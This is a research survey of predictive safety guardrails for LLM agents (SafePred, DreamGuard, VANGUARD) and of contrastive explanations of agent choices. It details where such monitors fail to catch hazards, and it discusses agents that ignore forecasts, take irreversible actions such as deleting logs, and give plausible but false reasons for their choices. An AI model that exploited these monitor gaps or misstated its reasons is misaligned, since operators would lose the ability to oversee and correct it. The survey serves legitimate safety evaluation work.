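SafePred counts a predicted consequence as a risk only if it breaks a written rule, so it can miss harms that the rules omit or describe vaguely. It also misses anything the checking model doesn't predict, including unusual conduct by the agent. SafePred prompts that model to consider which steps typically follow such an action in similar tasks. If a typical agent would keep the logs when time ran short, SafePred could approve the compression without predicting that this agent would delete them.

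### Predicting in numbers instead of words

DreamGuard predicts the effect of a proposed action without writing the prediction out. A small language model converts the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network keeps a summary of the run, updates it at every step, and predicts what it will be after the action. The system then calculates two scores from the predicted summary, one for an immediate hazard and one for risk that is building up.

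Lin and colleagues train the second score on runs with a known first hazard step. The target is 1 at that step and at the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 any earlier. The system averages this score in two ways, over a longer and a shorter stretch of the run, and combines the averages with the immediate-hazard score. Leaving out the weights, the rule is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

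so three weak signals of 0.3 produce a combined score of 0.66. DreamGuard interrupts the agent if a score passes a threshold set on safe runs.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, always before the first hazard step, and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 runs of each kind. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 seconds or more for SafePred. DreamGuard was not trained on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of mostly immediate hazards. There it flagged 77.2 per cent of unsafe runs, but only 34.8 per cent before the first hazard step.

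Its warnings on SafetyDrift came 3.63 steps ahead on average, although the training targets treated anything more than three steps ahead as free of risk. This may be because the network learned to recognise the kinds of task that end badly in this benchmark, without predicting how each run would unfold.

Lin and colleagues also ran 100 cases live, with GPT-5.1 as the agent. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 35 ended safely with DreamGuard, 32 with TS-Guard, and 9 without a guardrail. Lin and colleagues describe TS-Guard as mainly reacting to the current action, so DreamGuard's advantage from prediction was at most three cases. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with each guardrail.

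DreamGuard may miss hazards unlike those in its training runs, and an operator would find these misses hard to notice. A score of 0.66 does not describe the predicted future it was based on, so nobody can check whether that future was the right one. DreamGuard also learned to predict an agent's next actions from the agents in those runs, and the agent it is guarding may behave differently.

### Rewarding forecasts that help

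A forecast can be mostly accurate and still leave out the hazard. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, give the example of an agent that plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The agent had earlier set up a graphics program that works only with the old driver. A prediction that the update will succeed and the training will start would be correct, but it would not help a guardrail because it omits that the update will break the graphics program.

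They therefore train a guard model, VANGUARD, to make forecasts that support good safety judgements. VANGUARD, which they built from Qwen3-8B, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next. It then uses this summary and the run so far to label the run safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. In training, it writes eight summaries for each unfinished run and makes eight judgements from each summary. A summary earns

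reward = 0.5 × similarity to what happened next + 0.5 × average reward of its judgements.

A summary with a similarity of 0.8 that leads to judgements averaging 0.5 scores 0.65. A summary with a similarity of 0.6 that leads to judgements averaging 0.9 scores 0.75, so training would favour it over the more faithful summary.

With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes averaged 7.1 per cent across four benchmarks with the method, compared with 39.7 per cent without a guardrail and an average of 23.0 per cent with six other defences. The table compares versions of the method on three of the benchmarks, and the figures for harmless tasks come from one of those three.

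| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| No forecast before judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Summaries rewarded only for similarity | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Summaries rewarded only for useful judgements | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| True future supplied to the judge | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Still, forecasting helped, and rewarding both accuracy and usefulness worked better than rewarding either alone. Giving the guard the true future removed only about a quarter of the remaining unsafe outcomes, so most of them had some other cause, such as a wrong judgement about the future it was shown.

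VANGUARD was worse at foreseeing hazards when it had to decide early. On the same three benchmarks, 28.0 per cent of outcomes were unsafe when it was given only the first quarter of each run, and 17.5 per cent were unsafe when it was given the first half.

VANGUARD also depends on a model of the agent, since it is prompted to predict what the agent will most likely do next. The training runs came from a different agent, an uncensored version of Qwen 3.5, and another model made up the outputs of its tools. VANGUARD may therefore miss hazards that arise from behaviour specific to the agent it guards, or from real tools that behave differently from the simulated ones.

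A forecast of the most likely future also leaves out less likely outcomes. When the maintenance agent starts compressing, it will most likely finish in time, so an accurate summary would describe a successful backup and omit the 24 per cent chance of losing the logs. VANGUARD could still label the run potentially unsafe, but that label does not block an action. SafePred has a similar weakness because it gives one prediction per action. A guardrail could find other outcomes by sampling many forecasts for the same action and counting how they end. This would take more time and would still reveal only the futures that its model can generate.

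## Do forecasts of harm make agents act more safely?

SafePred, DreamGuard and VANGUARD all made agents safer in their developers' tests. But besides forecasting harm, a guardrail interrupts the agent, makes it reconsider and blocks some of its actions, and any of these could make a run safer even if the forecast were useless. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Weixiang Zhao and colleagues tried to find out how much the forecasts themselves contribute.

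### Three ways to use a forecast

The researchers ran the same agents in three settings. With no prediction, the agent proposes an action and the software carries it out, subject to the usual permissions. With optional advice, the agent can send a proposed action to a predictor, which estimates and explains the risk, before deciding what to do. With an enforced check, a guard sends every eligible action to the predictor and blocks any rated too risky. The agent must then propose another action, which is checked the same way. In the main comparison, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

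One test environment came from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It has 210 office-style tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are harmless, but the agent can break rules while doing the task by using a forbidden tool, opening the wrong record or passing information to someone who should not have it. An agent can therefore give a perfect final answer after an unsafe run. The safety score starts at 100 and falls with the number and seriousness of violations. A separate score out of 100 measures task completion and gives partial credit.

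The other environment, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks. It checks for safety at particular moments during a task. For example, the agent has to wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it, because wiping it afterwards would leave the same tidy scene but a dirty apple. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent completes the task and passes all the safety checks that apply.

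### What the forecasts changed

The office scores are out of 100 and the household figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Setting | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: task success | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| | Enforced check | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
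| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | Optional advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
| | Enforced check | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | Optional advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | Enforced check | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | Optional advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
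| | Enforced check | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

In the office tasks, optional advice lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 points. The enforced check raised it by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2 points. For GLM, the check raised safety by 10.1 points but lowered completion by 8.4 points.

Changes of two points or less are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen with two other predictors and ran a separate baseline without predictions for each pairing. These baselines should differ only by chance, and Qwen's safety scores on them were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Optional advice does seem to have made Qwen less safe, since its score fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three predictors. The enforced check helped with all three, though by only 2.7 points with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.7 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

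The household results are even noisier. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of safe success fell by 5.5 points when advice was available, but it never used that option, so the advice itself can't have caused the fall. Compared with that change, only Gemini's gain of 12.6 points from the enforced check stands out clearly. GLM's loss of 7.1 points might be real, and the check made no detectable difference to the other two models.

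The enforced check also required more computation. Office tasks used an average of about 135,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) without predictions and about 850,000 with the check, or 6.3 times as many. For household tasks, the check multiplied token use by 3.2. Most of the extra text came from the agent's revised plans and from repeated calls to the predictor, each of which included the history and rules.

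### Why optional advice did so little

Agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of office runs and in 0 to 16 per cent of household runs. In the office tasks, agents changed their action after about nine in ten consultations but did not become much safer. The recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe ranged from 0 to 20 per cent.

One reason may be that the agents took a low risk estimate as approval. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it, because filing could not be undone. The predictor put the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The run shows how a wrong forecast can lead an agent to stop looking for problems, but a single run can't show that the advice did harm, because an agent without a predictor might have filed the same report.

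An agent can also misuse accurate forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator to consult during four kinds of task, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so it correctly showed what any action would do, but seven of the nine models did no better on average with it available. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40 to 36 per cent. GPT-5 consulted the simulator in 21 per cent of cases, and its success rate rose only from 47 to 48 per cent.

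The agents' reluctance to consult the simulator was only part of the problem. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every case, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, performance fell further on all four kinds of task. Qian and colleagues found that agents misread the results, went round in loops or kept planning without making progress. Agents that consulted the simulator more often tended to do worse, though they may have consulted it more because they were already stuck. These are older models, and the tests measured task success instead of safety, but the results show that an accurate forecast doesn't help an agent that can't work out how to use it.

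### Seeing risks further ahead

To test the forecasts separately from the agents, Zhao and colleagues stopped recorded runs at some action and asked seven models whether a later action would be risky. The forecasts covered up to six actions in office tasks, counting the current one, and up to three in household tasks.

As in tests of self-prediction, high accuracy could hide a failure to detect rare events. If 10 actions out of 100 are risky, a predictor that flags two of them and nothing else is right 92 per cent of the time but detects only 20 per cent of the risks. Several real models showed this pattern. The share of risky actions they detected dropped sharply when they predicted beyond the current action, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments,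 kept a fairly steady detection rate when it judged the later action directly.

Part of this difficulty comes from having to predict the agent's choices as well as their consequences. The question was about one particular later action, so a forecast that correctly described a danger but placed it one step too early would count as wrong. Low scores at long horizons could therefore come from failing to predict the agent's actions, their consequences, or both, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

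### Turning the forecast upside down

In one experiment on the office tasks, the researchers kept the enforced check but reversed its judgements, so that it allowed actions the predictor considered risky and blocked those it considered safe. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, though it should have fallen sharply if accurate forecasts were producing the safety gains. Its completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

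The earlier example with 100 actions shows how this can happen. The normal check blocks the two risky actions it detected and lets through the other 98, including eight risky ones. The reversed check lets through only the two flagged actions and blocks the rest, so the number of risky actions carried out falls from eight to two. Blocking every action would earn a perfect safety score because the agent could not break any rules. Gemini's results under the reversed check were close to this, with 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

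A high safety score can therefore come from blocking alone. But Qwen still completed most of its work under the normal check, so the check must have been fairly selective, and blocking alone may not explain all of its benefit. Liu and colleagues avoid rewarding inactivity by multiplying safety by a score that depends mainly on task completion. A rough version of their measure, multiplying the average safety and completion scores as fractions, gives Qwen 0.64 without predictions, 0.70 with the normal check and 0.12 with the reversed one. The normal check also comes out ahead for the other three models, but by only 0.02 or 0.03. To measure what foresight added, the researchers would also need to test a guard that blocks the same number of actions at random, which they did not do.

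When the researchers kept the judgement but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. GLM's scores changed in the same directions. For these two models, a useful explanation seems mainly to help the agent find a permitted way to finish the job. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell, which suggests that it was also using the explanation to avoid violations.

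### Recognising a hazard and removing it

Agents may fail to act on dangers they can recognise. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink where the agent is about to wash a knife. They asked eleven models to identify hazards in a scene. In a separate session, they asked each model to choose the agent's next action and told it to deal with any hazard before continuing the task.

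Given a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5 per cent of the hazards but chose the right action to remove them in only 60.1 per cent of cases. High costs limited its test to 100 examples. The gap was larger for Qwen 3 VL 32B, which identified 57.2 per cent of the hazards and chose the right action in 19.7 per cent of cases. When there was no hazard, Qwen chose the expected action 80.7 per cent of the time, so it could plan ordinary steps. Most wrong actions in hazardous scenes continued the assigned task.

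The recognition scores may be inflated, because nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. A model that often reports hazards will catch more of the real ones, although it also had to describe the correct hazard to score.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then gave the agent the verdict of a safety judge, a second copy of the same model that only looked for hazards. Qwen 3 VL 32B's rate of removing hazards rose from 19.7 to 32.5 per cent. For misuse of appliances, the rate rose from 0.7 to 71.1 per cent, but for fire hazards it fell from 71.2 to 43.7 per cent. Advice can help a great deal when the agent receives it without having to ask, but the effect depends on the hazard.

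Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap inside a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid of walls, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated from its activations where it "believed" it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They defined the gap for an action a as

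R = max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)],

where E[V(a)] is the expected value of the position that a leads to, given the estimated belief, and the maximum is over all available actions a′. If going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.6. An agent that always took the best action by its own lights would have a gap of zero.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning brought its actions closer to its estimated beliefs and values but did not make the estimated position more accurate. The beliefs and values are both estimated indirectly, and errors in those estimates could show a gap where none exists.

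The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings in separate queries. In three cases where it had walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases were chosen because the model had failed, so they can't show how common this is. The researchers also examined a larger sample of 161 moments when the model switched from a good move to a worse one partway through its reasoning. In 66 of them, all six of its reports about the current situation stayed correct, so mistaken reports can't explain those 66 switches.

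### Telling three failures apart

These experiments suggest three ways a forecast can fail to make an agent safer. The forecast may be wrong, the agent may not use it, or each step may pass its check while the steps together cause harm. The maintenance agent could lose the logs in any of these ways. It might forecast that compression will finish by two when it won't. It might correctly forecast that deleting the logs is irreversible and delete them anyway. Or it might move them to a temporary folder, which loses nothing, and later restart the server, which is routine but empties temporary folders.

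Testers can check a forecast against what happens, without looking at the agent's decision. They can also give the agent the true result and see whether it acts more safely. Zhao and colleagues did this by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the office environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with predicted results to 82.4 with observed ones, and it completed slightly more of its work, so poor forecasts had probably worsened its performance. Qwen and GLM were no safer with observed results.

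To show that an agent ignored a correct forecast, testers need to know that the forecast was correct and that the agent had it when it chose. The exact simulator used by Qian and colleagues meets both conditions whenever an agent consulted it. The kitchen and grid experiments provide weaker evidence that the agent had the forecast, because the models identified the danger in a separate query. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that such a query may bring out information that played no part in the original decision. A stronger test is to change only the forecast. If the agent acts the same way whether it reads "this will destroy the only copy" or "this is safe", it isn't using the forecast.

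The evidence that safe steps can add up to an unsafe course of action is the weakest. Qwen still committed violations when the guard had tested its actions in the isolated copy, with a safety score of 84.7, but some of these may have come from actions the guard did not examine or rules its checks left out. Liu and colleagues found that violations accumulate as runs get longer, but this could simply be because longer runs offer more chances to make a mistake. Clear evidence would require a run in which every action passes a correct check on its own but the complete record still breaks a rule.

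Each failure needs a different remedy. A better predictor, or a trial run in a copy, helps when forecasts are wrong. An enforced check helps when the agent would ignore a good forecast, because the agent can't overrule the check. This may be why enforcement raised office safety scores, while optional advice did not reliably raise them. Neither remedy will stop the restart from erasing the logs if the guard checks only whether restarting a server is normally safe. The guard would also have to track where the only copy of the logs is.

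## What does it mean to explain a choice by the options rejected?

An operator may want to know why an agent chose one action instead of another. The right answer depends on which other action the operator has in mind. Philosophers have explained why with examples about a famine, a disease and an invitation to a university.

### The cause that makes the difference

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. An Indian peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both are real causes, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries did not. In the literature on contrastive explanation, the "that" in "why this rather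 than that?" is called the foil. When someone makes a choice, the foil is the rejected alternative.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, restate Lipton's 1990 condition that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q not happening. For example, suppose Smith developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference only if Jones had no syphilis.

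Lipton's condition is stricter than an earlier one from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's condition, because Oxford's invitation would correspond to it. Lipton admits that his account is unfinished. He doesn't define which events correspond, or say what to cite when there are several differences and some favour P while others favour Q.

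Ideally, he writes, we would compare a case with itself in a world where the outcome was different. Nobody can observe that world, so we have to compare Smith with Jones instead. A tester can get closer to the ideal by rerunning an AI system with one fact changed, but still has to guess which fact to change.

Random sampling limits what any such explanation can cover. Suppose that, given exactly the same input, the maintenance agent compresses the logs in six runs out of ten and deletes them in three. Only the random draw differs between these runs. A true explanation can therefore show why compression was the likelier choice, but not why the agent compressed the logs on this particular night.

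### Different rivals, different answers

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other. Miller concludes that people ask why one thing happened instead of another (the foil), that they expect one or two causes out of many, and that causes satisfy them better than probabilities do. His example is a program that identifies spiders, beetles and similar animals from pictures. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the program only needs to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the eyes and wings, even if it used them. Miller notes that some philosophers think questions asked from curiosity have no foil. But an operator who asks about a surprising action usually has a foil in mind, which is the action they expected.

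Suppose the maintenance agent compressed the logs. If the administrator asks "why compress rather than delete?", a good answer is that compression keeps the contents of the logs and deletion destroys them. This doesn't answer "why compress rather than wait?", because waiting also keeps the logs. A good answer to that question is that compression might free enough space for the backup, while waiting for an administrator who isn't replying probably would not. But the need for space doesn't explain why the agent chose compression over deletion, because deletion frees the space in seconds.

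If the administrator asks only "why did you compress the logs?", the agent has to guess the foil. It could try to answer for every foil at once by explaining why it compressed the logs rather than not compressing them. According to Miller, Lipton argued that this means giving all the causes of the choice, which is more than most people want to hear.

### Four claims about a rejected alternative

An agent might give at least four kinds of reason for not taking an option, and a tester would need different evidence to confirm each.

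The agent may never have considered the option, perhaps moving the logs to another server. If a program lists the options it examines, a tester can check whether this one is there. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model may weigh an option without writing about it. The tester can also add a neutral mention of the other server to the prompt and run the agent again. If the agent now often moves the logs, it had probably overlooked the option before, although the mention may also have encouraged the choice. The tester can estimate that effect by mentioning an equally unfamiliar but useless option in other runs and seeing how often the agent picks it.

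A constraint may have ruled the option out, such as an instruction never to delete files without permission. The tester should first check that the rule exists. While it is in force, making deletion more attractive should not change the agent's choice. Once the tester removes the rule, the attractiveness of deletion should start to matter, though the agent may still keep the logs if deletion remains the worst option. But if the agent deletes the logs despite the rule once the backup becomes important enough, it was treating the rule as one consideration among several.

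An agent may reject an option because it scored worse. In the earlier example, an agent that wrongly predicted it would never delete logs under time pressure estimated an expected loss of 6 from compressing and 16 from waiting. To confirm that it compressed for this reason, a tester needs a record of the scores and evidence that they determined the choice. If they did, changing the situation so that waiting has the lower expected loss should make the agent wait. Many language models do not calculate such scores. They do assign each response a probability, but a low probability of waiting only means that the model seldom waits and does not explain why.

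Finally, the agent might have chosen the option if some fact had been different. Let r be the chance that the administrator replies in time. By the agent's estimates, waiting has the lower expected loss when

20 × (1 − r) < 6, so r > 0.7.

The agent could therefore claim that it would have waited if the administrator had replied on more than 70 per cent of nights. A tester can change the reply rate in the agent's records to 80 per cent, change nothing else, and run the agent several times in fresh contexts. The claim is right only if the agent switches to waiting. If it switches to deleting, the reply rate affected its choice, but not in the way it claimed.

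Some of these claims exclude each other. An option the agent never considered can't have lost a comparison the agent made, even if a later calculation shows it would have lost.

### A good reason that was not the reason

Explaining a choice means saying what caused it. Justifying a choice, in Miller's sense, means saying why it is good, which need not involve describing how the system reached it. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Herrera (2025) draws a related distinction between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result, and plausible ones, which their audience finds understandable and convincing whether or not they are faithful.

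Suppose the harness shows the maintenance agent a menu of options with "compress" at the top. The agent compresses the logs and reports that it did so because deletion cannot be undone. A tester then moves "delete" to the top, changes nothing else, and the agent deletes the logs in nine runs out of ten. Menu position mostly determined the choice, as position did for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. The agent's report gave a true and good reason to compress the logs rather than delete them, but it was a false explanation of why the agent did so. An administrator who believed it would wrongly expect the logs to be safe even if a software update moved "delete" to the top.

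A report can also be a true explanation but a poor justification. The agent that compressed because it compared a loss of 6 with a loss of 16 can truthfully report that comparison. The comparison is a poor justification because the agent had misjudged its own behaviour, and the real expected loss from compressing was 25.2. This report is more useful to the administrator than the first one because it shows which estimate to correct.

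Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to earn a person's trust, the explainer may see persuading them as more important than telling them the true cause.

### Planning again with the alternative built in

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, usually at the lowest cost it can find. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans and collected 168 questions about them. About 90 per cent were contrastive questions about particular decisions, and the commonest type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan used an action rather than not using it. Their method answers such questions in four steps:

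1. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another.
2. The software turns the alternative into a constraint, such as "the plan must not contain this action".
3. The same planner solves the problem again with the constraint added.
4. The software checks that the new plan is valid for the original problem and shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences.

The table applies the method to a planner in charge of the full disk. The costs are invented, and to keep the example simple, the outcome of every action is certain. Compressing the logs costs 5 units, moving them to another server costs 13, deleting them costs 100, and running the backup costs 2. Missing the backup costs 20.

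| Question | Constraint | Best plan found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original plan) | None | Compress, then back up | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Why compress rather than delete? | Start by deleting the logs | Delete, then back up | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| Why compress rather than wait? | Leave the logs alone until the administrator replies | Wait and miss the backup | 20 |
| Why compress rather than not compress? | Do not compress | Move the logs, then back up | 13 + 2 = 15 |

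The answer to the second question is that waiting would cost 13 units more because the backup would fail. The administrator can dispute one of the costs, or add another constraint to the new plan and ask again.

The comparison shows what the alternative would have cost according to the planner's model, but not how the planner arrived at its original plan. Krarup and colleagues say their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process. The planner may never have examined the plan that moves the logs until the administrator's question forced it to. In that case, the alternative's cost of 15 is a justification for the original plan, but it would be false to say that the planner rejected the alternative because of that cost.

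Sometimes the rejected alternative is better. Krarup and colleagues automatically generated questions about plans for standard planning problems, and on the harder problems many of the constrained plans beat the original. The largest improvement reduced a plan's cost of 256 by about 85. In such cases, the only true answer to "why not the other plan?" is that the planner had not found it. The planner also failed to find a plan in time for 86 of 840 constrained problems, none of which had been proved impossible. A system that reported "a constraint rules this out" whenever its search failed would sometimes be wrong.

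In a further study, 20 volunteers used the software to understand a plan for warehouse robots. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and the others saw only the two plans. The first group typically responded "somewhat agree" to statements that the explanations were satisfying, while the second typically responded "neutral". Because the study measured satisfaction, it is evidence that the comparisons were plausible, but not that they improved anyone's predictions of the planner. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the choice of an action.

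### What separates a label from its rival

A neural network has no list of actions and costs from which to make a new plan, so researchers look for the input features that favoured the chosen answer over the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers, networks that choose one label from a fixed set.

The last layer of such a network receives a list of numbers h that represents the input. Each label has its own list of weights w, and its score is w · h, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The chosen label beats its rival by

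(w_chosen − w_rival) · h.

Suppose a network guesses people's jobs from short biographies, and h has only two numbers: 2 for the amount of medical vocabulary and 1 for mentions of teeth. The weights are 3 and 2 for "dentist", 3 and −1 for "surgeon", and −2 and 0 for "accountant". The scores are then 8, 5 and −4, so the network chooses "dentist". "Dentist" beats "surgeon" by 3 points, all from the mention of teeth, because both labels give medical vocabulary the same weight. It beats "accountant" by 12 points, 10 of them from the medical vocabulary. The mention of teeth therefore explains why the network chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon", while the medical vocabulary mostly explains why it did not choose "accountant".

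In a real network the numbers in h have no such convenient meanings. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove a feature, either by masking words in the text or by erasing information from h. They keep only the part of h that separates the two labels and calculate how far the chosen label's share of their combined probability falls:

effect = p_chosen / (p_chosen + p_rival) before − the same share after.

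If "paralegal" has a probability of 0.6 and "attorney" 0.2, paralegal's share of their combined probability is 0.75. If removing a feature changes both probabilities to 0.3, the share drops to 0.5, so the feature's effect is 0.25.

One study tested a RoBERTa model trained to recognise 27 professions. When the model chose "paralegal", masking names and pronouns reduced the share for "paralegal" by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but by only 0.02 points against "composer". In the training data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. The model evidently used signs of gender to distinguish two similar jobs, a bias that is easy to miss if one asks only why it chose "paralegal".

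Erasing gender from h had a much larger effect for the same pair, 0.804. The erasure removes every direction in h that correlates linearly with gender, so it may also remove some information about the job itself. If erasing a feature has no effect, that shows only that the last layer did not use it in this form, and an earlier layer may have used it. The method also compares just two labels at a time from a fixed set, whereas an agent has no fixed set of responses to a full disk.

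### Asking a language model

Researchers can apply the same idea to a language model's choice of its next word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) estimates how much each input word contributes to the model predicting one word instead of another. The method requires access to the model's internals and explains only one word at a time, so most operators ask the model to explain its choice instead.

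An operator can ask a model why it chose one option over another, as in "Why did you compress the logs rather than wait?" The answer is easy to get and can mention any consideration, including ones that no list of features contains. But a language model produces its answer by continuing a text that already includes its choice. It can write a good argument for that choice whatever caused it, so researchers have to test separately whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

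Asking for the smallest change that would have flipped the choice gives a tester more to check. If the agent answers that it would have waited had the administrator usually replied at night, the tester can make that change and see whether it waits. This answer is a counterfactual explanation, which *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that people often confuse with a contrastive one. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, while a contrastive explanation describes the difference between two outcomes. They are hard to tell apart when there are only two options. With three, the operator should ask what would have made the agent wait, because a change that only stops it compressing could lead it to delete.

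The tester also has to check that the change is the smallest one that would alter the choice. Suppose the agent says it would have waited if the administrator replied on 70 per cent of nights, but in tests it already waits at 30 per cent. It has correctly named a fact that influences its choice but is wrong about the point at which its choice changes. The tester also needs to define "smallest", since adding one word to the instructions can matter more than rewriting a page of them. Even a change that alters the choice may reveal nothing about the agent's reasons, since almost any agent would wait if the instructions included "wait for me tonight, whatever happens".

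### Beating a weak rival

A contrastive explanation can make a bad decision look good by comparing it with something worse. In the earlier example, the true expected losses were 25.2 for compressing the logs, 100 for deleting them and 16 for waiting. If the agent reports that it compressed the logs because deleting them would have had about four times the expected loss, the report may be true, but it hides that waiting was better.

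The rejected alternative can also be weak because of how the software constructs it. In one example from Krarup and colleagues, a plan for two warehouse robots takes about 20 minutes, and a user asks why one of them does not prepare an additional shelf. The planner produces a plan of about 23 minutes in which the robot prepares the shelf but nobody uses it. A user who had some purpose in mind for the shelf learns little from this. When the researchers required the action to contribute to the goal, the best plan found took about 29 minutes. That was still slower than the original plan, but it was a version of the suggestion that the user might have meant.

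Letting the questioner name the alternative prevents the system from picking an easy one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* argues that the alternative should represent the person's own reasoning about the decision, so that the explanation addresses where that reasoning went wrong. Neither approach helps with options the questioner isn't aware of. For example, an administrator who has forgotten about a second server won't ask why the agent didn't use it.

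Asking a more general question helps with this. When the administrator asked the planner why it compressed the logs at all, the planner had to find the best plan without compression, which cost 15, and could not use the one that cost 102. Similarly, an agent that scores its options can report the runner-up. But both safeguards rely on the system's own model, so the agent that misjudged its behaviour would correctly name waiting as the runner-up and then wrongly claim that compressing was better.

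The harness can also make the agent record its options before it acts, so that it can't substitute a weaker alternative afterwards. Because the recorded list might contain only weak options, the operator can describe the situation to a separate model, without revealing what the agent did, and ask what it would consider doing. The agent then has to explain why it chose its action over the best of those suggestions.

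## Are a model's stated reasons for rejecting an option the real ones?

When a model says it rejected an option because the option lacked something, a tester can add what was missing and ask again. If the lack counted against the option, the model should now be more likely to choose it. Rastogi (2026) ran this test on six small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The test bears on one of the four kinds of claim about a rejected alternative, the claim that a different fact would have changed the choice.

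### Supplying the missing fact

The questions came from the public dataset 2WikiMultihopQA. Each question listed four or six candidate answers, with a short profile of each. A model chose a candidate, then named another candidate it had ruled out and stated what that candidate's profile lacked.

One question asked which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B saw profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* (1921) because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked the question again in five fresh contexts:

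1. With nothing changed, the model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* again.
2. With a sentence added to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence.
3. With an irrelevant sentence of about the same length added there instead, the model kept its choice and repeated its complaint. The sentence described the film as the 39th season of a Chilean football division.
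4. With the sentence about the director added to *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned, it kept its choice.
5. With the irrelevant sentence added to *The Subterraneans*, it kept its choice.

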